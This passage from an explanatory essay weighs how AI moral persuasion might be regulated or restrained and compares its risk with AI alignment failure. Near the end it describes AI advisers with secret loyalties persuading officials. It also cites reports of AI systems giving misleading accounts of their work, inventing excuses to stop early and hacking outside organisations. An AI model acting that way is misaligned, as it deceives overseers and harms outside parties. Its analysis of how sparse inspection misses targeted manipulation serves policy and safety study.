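A different part of the Act may matter more for large campaigns. Companies that make the most advanced models must address large-scale risks, and the Hellenic Copyright Organization lists harmful manipulation among them. The accompanying voluntary code of practice covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour. But its focus is on large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions, so one movement's few hundred converts would probably be too few to count.

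### China and the American states

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025 that went further than Article 5 in some ways. They forbade providers to use algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions, with no separate requirement of significant harm. Providers also could not design services with the goal of controlling users' psychology or making them dependent. Services had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

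On paper, those rules would have a better chance of stopping the missionary chatbot. But the same draft required providers to train their systems on data that fits "core socialist values", and it banned content that carries out illegal religious activities. It would have protected Alice from some unofficial persuasion, such as the small movement's, while building the state's persuasion into the product.

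American state laws have mostly aimed to prevent suicide and to keep people from mistaking AI for humans. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires them to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules but requires the three-hourly reminders only for users known to be minors. Neither law limits what a companion may teach an adult about right and wrong. An older California law bans passing off a bot as a person to sell something or influence a vote, but it doesn't cover moral persuasion either.

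An American ban on moral persuasion by AI would face serious constitutional obstacles. Courts usually strike down laws that restrict speech because of its subject or message, unless the government shows that they are narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Religious and moral advocacy gets especially strong protection. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), the leaders of a religious movement were charged with fraud for claiming, among other things, that they could heal the sick. The Supreme Court ruled that a jury could not decide whether their religious doctrines were true. The same rule would obstruct a regulator who had to show that Alice's new creed harmed her by being false.

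Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as protected at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. But even if the chatbot has no free-speech rights, Alice and the movement that runs it do. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law interfered with their right to receive it.

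American law more readily protects people who want to be left alone. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them mail they considered sexually provocative. The householder made that judgement, so no official had to decide whether the material was offensive. A similar law could let Alice refuse AI messages about morality, but it would only help people who want to refuse them.

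### What developers forbid their own models to do

AI companies can set stricter rules than governments can, because a company can decide what its own product does. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, and it treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing to the person as a warning sign. Under the constitution, Claude should also be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people that even slight influence could affect a whole society.

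These rules would prevent much of what the missionary chatbot might do covertly. But they mainly cover how Claude treats the person it is talking to. Helping a user write a persuasive essay isn't dishonest under the constitution, and whether Claude should help depends on the likely harm. If Bob asked for a letter encouraging Alice to care about wildlife, Claude would have little reason to refuse.

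OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, similarly says that the assistant shouldn't steer users to pursue its own agenda. The 2025 versions also addressed persuasion of third parties. They prohibited political content tailored to exploit the characteristics or vulnerabilities of particular people or groups, but allowed political content for a broad audience. That rule would prohibit a message written to exploit Alice's personal history, if the message counted as political, but not a book of moral philosophy that Bob's AI had picked for her.

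Companies' frameworks for the most severe AI risks also differ on persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks. Its highest risk level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and left it to the Model Spec and its usage policies. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way likely to cause harm on a severe scale. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro under this framework and judged that it had not reached the threshold. Akbulut and colleagues' studies grew out of those tests.

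That threshold could matter for a model able to convert millions of people. But a company has to decide what counts as harm, which is no easier for Google than for a court. Companies can also change their rules at any time, as OpenAI did, and the rules don't bind anyone who retrains a downloadable model to persuade, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

### Could rivals agree to hold back?

Christiano suggested that Alice and Bob could agree not to use some kinds of manipulation or race ahead of each other, and that whole societies could adopt similar norms. People who couldn't get everyone to agree might form communities with their own rules. He thought they might want to do this fairly early, especially if they suspected someone of bending the rules of society to gain power.

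Dai replied that a sane civilisation would already have many people working out how to define manipulation and enforce such agreements, but he thought almost nobody was doing so. He also thought that success might remove the need to solve metaphilosophy first, at least for preventing disastrous moral mistakes.

The parties could avoid some of the difficulty of defining manipulation by banning specific, checkable acts. For example, the poultry company and the animal-rights group could agree that their AIs won't start conversations with strangers, pose as friends, or test more than five versions of a message. They could also agree to publish how many versions they tested, so readers would know how much to discount each argument. But each side would look for tactics not on the list, and capable AI would probably find them quickly.

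The contest over Alice's support in the land dispute shows why both sides might agree to limit their spending on persuasion. Without a limit, Bob and his opponent each spent 25 and could expect a net gain of 25. If they both agreed to spend 1, each could expect a net gain of 49. Even unequal rivals could benefit. If Bob's message is ten times as easy to sell, each side spends 8.3 without a limit, and Bob wins 91% of the time. Cutting both sides' spending to 1 saves each of them 7.3 and leaves the odds unchanged.

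But Bob would have no reason to accept a rule that cut his chance of winning from 91% to 50%. Rivals are therefore more likely to agree to limit effort than to remove the advantage of messages that spread easily, though that advantage worried Christiano more. This is a good reason to agree early, when nobody knows whose message will spread more easily and each side might accept a rule that gives them equal chances.

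### Catching the side that cheats

Each side can gain by breaking an agreement. If Bob spends the agreed 1 and his opponent secretly spends 9, the opponent can expect 81 instead of 49. If there is a 90% chance after each contest that another will follow, and both sides return to the full race as soon as either discovers cheating, a side gains by cheating unless the chance of discovery is at least about 15% per contest.

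Compliance would be easy to check for billboards but not for private conversations. Suppose one side's AI holds a million conversations and an inspector reads 1,000 at random. If 1% of the million break the rules, the inspector will almost certainly find some that do. If the AI breaks the rules in only 100 conversations, each with a carefully chosen person, the inspector has less than a 10% chance of reading any of them. Inspection can therefore deter mass campaigns but miss an attack on a few influential people, and it works only if the inspector can recognise a violation.

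Reading more conversations would help, but people discuss their moral doubts less freely if an inspector might read what they say. Under the EU guidelines, AI providers are expected to guard against foreseeable misuse, but any monitoring shouldn't become general surveillance of what the businesses and others using their systems do. An AI inspector that reported only violations would be less intrusive, provided both sides trusted it.

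Persuasion also weakens retaliation, the usual punishment for breaking an agreement. A company will retaliate when a rival breaks a price agreement because it still wants to sell its own goods, but the poultry company's owners may no longer want to retaliate if the animal-rights group has secretly converted them.

### Deposits and liability

Christiano also suggested that anyone who wants Alice's attention should pay a deposit or accept legal liability for harm she would recognise on reflection.

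Suppose a manipulative message is worth 5 to its sender on average, including the times it fails. If Alice's AI catches 20% of such messages, the deposit must be at least 25 to make them unprofitable. If it also wrongly flags 5% of honest messages, an honest sender loses 1.25 per message on average. In general, at the smallest deposit that deters manipulation, the honest sender's expected loss is the manipulator's expected gain times the false alarm rate, divided by the detection rate.

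A detector that can't tell honest messages from manipulative ones flags both equally often, so honest senders lose as much as manipulators stand to gain. Alice is in roughly this position with the patient correspondent who selects only some of his messages. The deposits would also hurt poor senders most. A slaughterhouse worker with something important to tell her might not have 25 to put down, while the poultry company could easily pay thousands of deposits.

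Someone also has to decide when senders lose their deposit. If Alice decides after reading the message, a successful manipulator will get his deposit back, because she will be grateful to him. The paperclip enthusiast, for example, would have refunded the marketer. An independent panel that hadn't spent months with the sender could decide instead, but it would need its own view of what counts as a good moral argument.

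Courts have found a partial way around this in disputes over gifts. In the English case *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood, promised to give up her property, and handed over almost all of it. After leaving, she sued to recover what remained. The court considered the power the sisterhood's head had over her and her lack of independent advice, so it didn't have to decide whether the sisterhood's beliefs were true. The judges thought she could have cancelled the gifts, but most held that she had waited too long.

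A similar rule could apply to AI. The law could presume undue influence when someone makes a large gift to the people behind a chatbot she has relied on for months, unless she first received independent advice. It could presume the same when she tells her own AI to commit its resources permanently to the chatbot's cause. This would give Alice a way to recover her donations, and perhaps to cancel the instruction to create as many minds as possible. But someone has to bring the case, and Alice wouldn't sue while the chatbot kept her convinced. The woman in 1887 sued only after she had left.

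### Methods, targets or undisclosed AI

A government or a group of rivals could ban certain methods of persuasion, attempts to persuade certain people, or disguised AI persuasion.

| Ban | Possible rule | Advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | No false claims, false urgency or exploitation of guilt | Covers all topics and audiences | Selective but accurate arguments remain legal |
| Targets | No unrequested AI persuasion of children, assembly members or anyone who opts out | The contact itself is the violation | Willing adults, and people who repeat an AI's arguments |
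| Undisclosed AI | Every AI must state what it is, whom it serves and what it wants | No need to judge the arguments | Open persuasion can still succeed |

Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies suggest that banning particular methods of persuasion, such as false claims, would leave most persuasion in place, even though this is the restriction that sounds most like a ban on manipulation. The ban would still be worth having, because false claims waste Alice's time and insult her judgement.

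Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required some AI disclosure, including telling people when they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes these rules as a way to reduce deception and manipulation and to help people make informed choices. Telling people only that they are dealing with an AI probably won't do much. In the tests in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, what mattered was telling people that the chatbot was there to persuade them. A disclosure rule should therefore cover the AI's purpose and whom it acts for, although people may then discount good arguments as well as bad ones.

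A ban on targets is easiest to enforce when it depends on the recipient's choice. If Alice has opted out, the friendly correspondent breaks the rule by raising wildlife at all, however good his books are. Her AI can show that the contact happened, though it still has to show that an AI was behind it. Combining this right to opt out with disclosure of purpose would not require officials to define good moral reasoning, so it is more likely than a general ban to survive in court. The missionary chatbot would remain legal as long as it was honest about its aims and Alice kept choosing to talk to it.

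### Whom the restrictions would favour

Any restriction will hurt some people more than others, and Christiano expected the politics to be messy. Limits on AI persuasion would mostly help views that are already widespread, because parents, schools and churches can pass those on without AI. A small group that thinks everyone else is making a terrible mistake has none of those advantages, and cheap AI may be the first tool that lets it answer each person's objections. A ban in 1800 on the most effective new ways of changing people's moral views would have hurt abolitionists more than slaveholders.

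The first movement to benefit from AI persuasion could also gain from a later ban. If it used AI persuasion for five years and then supported a ban, it would keep its converts and stop its opponents from using AI to win them back. A fair agreement might have to let those opponents use AI persuasion too before the ban began, but that would prolong the practice the agreement was meant to end.

Governments are the hardest case because they write the rules and also do a great deal of persuasion. A state could forbid private missionary chatbots while giving every schoolchild an AI tutor that teaches official values. The EU's manipulation ban applies to public bodies, but each country decides whether and how much they can be fined for breaking it. The maximum fine is €1.5 million for the EU's own institutions and at least €35 million for a company.

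## How serious is this danger compared with AI that escapes its users' intentions?

Skilled people would need years to work out agreements and laws on persuasion, and they could instead spend those years on making AI do what its users intend. Barnes, Shah, Dai and Christiano have all given rough estimates for one or both problems. By their estimates, persuasion could matter about as much as alignment failure or a hundred times less.

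Alignment failure means that AI pursues goals its users never intended, perhaps even taking control away from people. Several of the estimates concern existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of most of the future's potential value.

### The published estimates

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes guessed that persuasion as a separate problem was maybe ten times smaller than alignment failure, though she didn't define what she was measuring.

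Shah gave his figures in a 2021 argument with Dai. He guessed that alignment failure was 100 times more likely than persuasion to cause an existential catastrophe if longtermists, people who give priority to the very long-run future, did nothing about either. Dai thought this was extreme and put the ratio between one and five. He asked whether Shah, assuming a 10% risk from alignment failure, put the risk from persuasion at only 1 in 1,000. Shah said that was about right.

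Dai also asked Christiano that year how much of the future's potential value people would lose by failing to deliberate correctly, and suggested it was easily more than half. Christiano guessed they would lose 10% to easy failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to hard ones.

In 2023 Christiano published a wider set of guesses, including a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. That figure combined 22% for an AI takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for other failures, such as people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. He warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

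| Author and year | Estimate | What it measures | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes, 2021 | 10 times smaller than alignment failure | Size of the threat, not defined further | Persuasion as a separate problem |
| Shah, 2021 | 1 in 1,000, or 100 times smaller than alignment failure | Chance of a catastrophe that solving persuasion alone would prevent | Persuasion |
| Dai, 2021 | Alignment failure 1 to 5 times larger | Ratio of the chances of catastrophe | Persuasion |
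| Dai, 2021 | More than 50% | Share of the future's value lost | All failures of deliberation |
| Christiano, 2021 | 10% easy, 10% hard | Share of the future's value lost | All failures of deliberation |
| Christiano, 2023 | 15% | Chance of irreversible damage without takeover or mass death | Persuasion and much else |

### Chances of disaster and shares of value

Christiano's two 10% figures total 20%, which is 200 times Shah's 1 in 1,000, but Christiano and Shah measured different things. A 10% loss of value could mean a one-in-ten chance of losing everything, or the certainty of a future that is a tenth worse than it could have been. Shah counted only catastrophes, so the second case would add nothing to his estimate. Bad deliberation also includes mistakes that people would make without any persuader. If persuasion caused a twentieth of the loss, Christiano's 20% would shrink to 1%.

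Shah disliked counting lost value at all. People want different things, so nobody will get exactly the future they would choose. He found it odd to call the difference a loss if nothing could have prevented it.

Shah's own measure also leaves a lot out, because it covers only the chance of a catastrophe that would not have happened in an otherwise identical world where someone had solved AI persuasion. Suppose there is a 5% chance that persuasion does enough damage to ruin the future, but in 98% of those cases something else would have ruined it anyway. Solving persuasion would then prevent a catastrophe only 0.1% of the time, which is Shah's figure. Dai gave his ratio before Shah spelled out this definition, so part of their disagreement may come from measuring different things.

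### Shah's case for a small number

Shah argued that several things have to go wrong together. People have to use AI to persuade one another instead of, say, retiring to a life of luxury in small communities. The persuaders' AI has to beat the defenders' AI, unless people choose not to defend themselves. The result has to be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

If each of these steps has a 10% chance, given the ones before it, the combined chance is 1 in 1,000. If each has a 40% chance, the combined chance is 6.4%, and a 10% risk from alignment failure is only about 1.6 times larger. So a moderate disagreement about each step is enough to get from Shah's estimate to Dai's.

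He next argued that many other risks look equally plausible. If he talked to lots of people for as long as he had talked to Dai and others about persuasion, he expected to find 10 to 300 other risks of similar size. He believed that his definition made these risks mutually exclusive, so their probabilities couldn't add up to more than 100%. That would cap each one at between 1 in 300 and 1 in 10. He expected the true figures to be lower still, because otherwise a catastrophe would be certain.

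But under his definition the risks can overlap. Suppose a sect converts most of a country and then makes its values permanent through irreversible commitments. Either solving persuasion or banning such commitments would have prevented this, so the disaster counts towards both risks, and the probabilities could add up to more than 100%. Many of the worst outcomes of persuasion need a second failure of this kind, so Shah's limit doesn't hold for them.

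The argument is still a good reason for caution about any danger that merely sounds plausible. Barnes also thought that most potential threats distract people from the biggest ones.

Someone raised a similar challenge elsewhere, asking Dai why bad philosophy should worry him more than economic policies that look good but aren't. He replied that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. If they can also recover from many of the other risks on Shah's list, the list would be shorter, though Shah had tried to count only risks as serious as persuasion. Dai has also said that his uncertainty about many of the details leaves a lot of room for risk. That is a fair objection to a confident estimate of 1 in 1,000, but uncertainty alone doesn't justify an estimate as high as Dai's.

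Shah's last argument was that if persuasion ever became a big enough problem to ruin the future, society would probably have been so bad at coordinating that other problems would have ruined the future too. He saw alignment as more of a technical challenge, so he thought solving it was more likely to prevent a catastrophe by itself.

### What recent evidence says about the premises

The use of AI for persuasion now looks like the most likely step in Shah's argument. Political campaigns, propagandists and advertisers already use AI this way, although they mostly want votes and sales and have little interest in anyone's basic values.

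The evidence on whether defence keeps up with attack is mixed. In *Import AI 422*, Clark (2025) described an experiment with about 9,000 people in which more capable models were more persuasive. That doesn't necessarily favour attackers, since defenders can use better models too. Even weak wardens succeeded, which supports Shah's optimism about crude manipulation, but most models scored near chance in *TASTE*, a more worrying result for moral arguments.

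Researchers know much less about whether people will choose to be protected, because most tests of protection gave it to participants without letting them choose. Shah didn't think it would be hugely terrible if a few people locked in bad values, as long as the vast majority did not, but no experiment has measured how many people would do so.

Dai and Christiano also disagreed about whether people recover from bad ideas. Someone Dai had once trusted with a great deal of his money later feared for Dai's life because Dai was going to get a COVID vaccine. Dai also thought that cable news and social media had damaged standards of reasoning without anyone intending it, and he wanted to know what would repair them. Persuasion about policy can fade within months, which is somewhat reassuring, but only for people who stop talking to the persuader.

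Christiano is more optimistic than Dai, but in 2023 he still thought the world was much less robust against takeover and other lasting failures than against extinction. He saw no outside feedback that would correct such failures. One reader disagreed, and thought the world was so robust that derailing it would take active effort.

Early lock-in may affect the estimates most. Christiano thought most of the loss from easy failures would come from people permanently locking in a mistaken view, and he called this one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He thought totalitarianism was a small part of this danger, though people often discuss the two together, and he wasn't sure whether a totalitarian society would handle it any worse than a global democracy.

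Suppose there is a 30% chance that persuasion leads a society badly astray, and nine in ten such societies eventually recover. The chance of lasting damage is then 3%. If half of the societies led astray lock in their mistake before they can recover, and nine in ten of the rest still recover, the chance rises to 16.5%. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 provide almost no evidence about how likely lock-in is, because no participant could make a change of mind permanent.

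### When misaligned AI does the persuading

The comparison also depends on how we count cases that involve both problems. Barnes suggested that about a quarter of catastrophes resembling alignment failure would involve society-wide persuasion, and that almost all would involve some deception. By her estimates, if the risk from alignment failure is 10%, persuasion as a separate problem adds 1 percentage point, but it also plays a significant part in 2.5 of the original 10 points.

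*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how persuasion and misalignment could combine inside a government. AI advisers might try to convince officials of particular falsehoods, either because the AIs seek power or because a foreign state has tampered with their training to give them secret loyalties. In the second case, the foreign state successfully persuades the official through an AI that is misaligned from the official's point of view.

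One sceptic compared such AIs to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field. These advisers have influence but haven't destroyed democracy. The sceptic expected serious trouble only from AI that was superhuman at persuasion or making decisions.

Barnes also tried to forecast which danger would arrive first. She estimated the chance that each of three kinds of persuasive AI would become possible at least a year before AI that could plan strategically over long periods, given about $100 million of extra investment:

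| Kind of AI | What it can do, for about half of the people who use it | Barnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | Becomes their most trusted source for several days, even after a warning that it may lie | 15% |
| Companion | Forms a bond within months and influences their opinions like a charismatic partner | 30% |
| Assistant | Becomes the adviser they turn to when they can't check the answer, and filters their news | 30% |

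She called these numbers "very made-up". Today's companions and assistants already do some of this for some people, but that doesn't show they could do it for half of all users.

She also doubted that the order of arrival was the right focus. She thought the bigger danger might come after people had solved alignment in a narrow sense but before they were wise enough to keep persuasion from distorting their reflection, which is Alice's situation.

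Alignment is not solved even in that narrow sense. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which draws mainly on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes AI systems whose work on very hard tasks is often extremely misleading. AIs have sometimes misled other AIs or invented nonsensical excuses for stopping early. AI agents have also hacked outside organisations. These failures fall far short of a takeover, but they are a reason not to rank persuasion as the greater danger merely because AI assistants seem helpful.

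### Have they changed their minds?

Barnes and Shah don't appear to have published newer estimates for persuasion, and Christiano's 2023 figures don't separate it from other mistakes. Dai hasn't published a new number either, but he sounds no less worried. In 2025 he warned that people might be unable to solve problems such as AI persuasion in time without a long pause in AI development. He also feared that a movement to solve them would attract people whose jobs and status depended on believing they had good solutions.

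By April 2026 Dai was saying that a good future seemed to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone would eventually agree with it, and that even this might not be enough. He thinks morality is largely a contest for status, and that people seldom discuss this because admitting it would lower their own status. He suspects that no technical or philosophical advance can fix this.

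### Which problem deserves more work?

A smaller danger can still deserve more work if hardly anyone is working on it. In 2021 Christiano considered the loss from bad deliberation about as important as alignment, but guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment. He saw this as a strong initial case for prioritizing it, though he would still give it less priority than Dai would.

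Shah disagreed. He thought alignment work was ten times more likely to target the right problem, because so little was known about future persuaders, but also that useful alignment work was ten times harder to produce. These factors cancelled out, leaving his 100-to-1 ratio in favour of alignment work about the same. He called the numbers very fake, and admitted before calculating that if the result favoured work on persuasion, he would probably distrust it and keep his view.

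His tenfold penalty for aiming at the wrong problem should be smaller now, because researchers can test defences against working systems, whereas in 2021 they had to guess what persuasive AI would be like. It still makes sense for some people to wait, as one reader of Christiano's 2023 estimates suggested, because the reader thought the danger of people going crazy would come later than the danger of takeover, when superhuman AI could do much of the work on it. But much of that work would be philosophical, and Dai expects even aligned AI to be better at creating new philosophical problems than at solving them.

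Work on one problem can also help with the other. Barnes thought that protecting people from manipulative systems would require progress on alignment, because an AI that defends its user against manipulation has to be honest with that user. But if alignment research cut the risk of alignment failure by 90% and did nothing about persuasion, the two risks she compared would be the same size.
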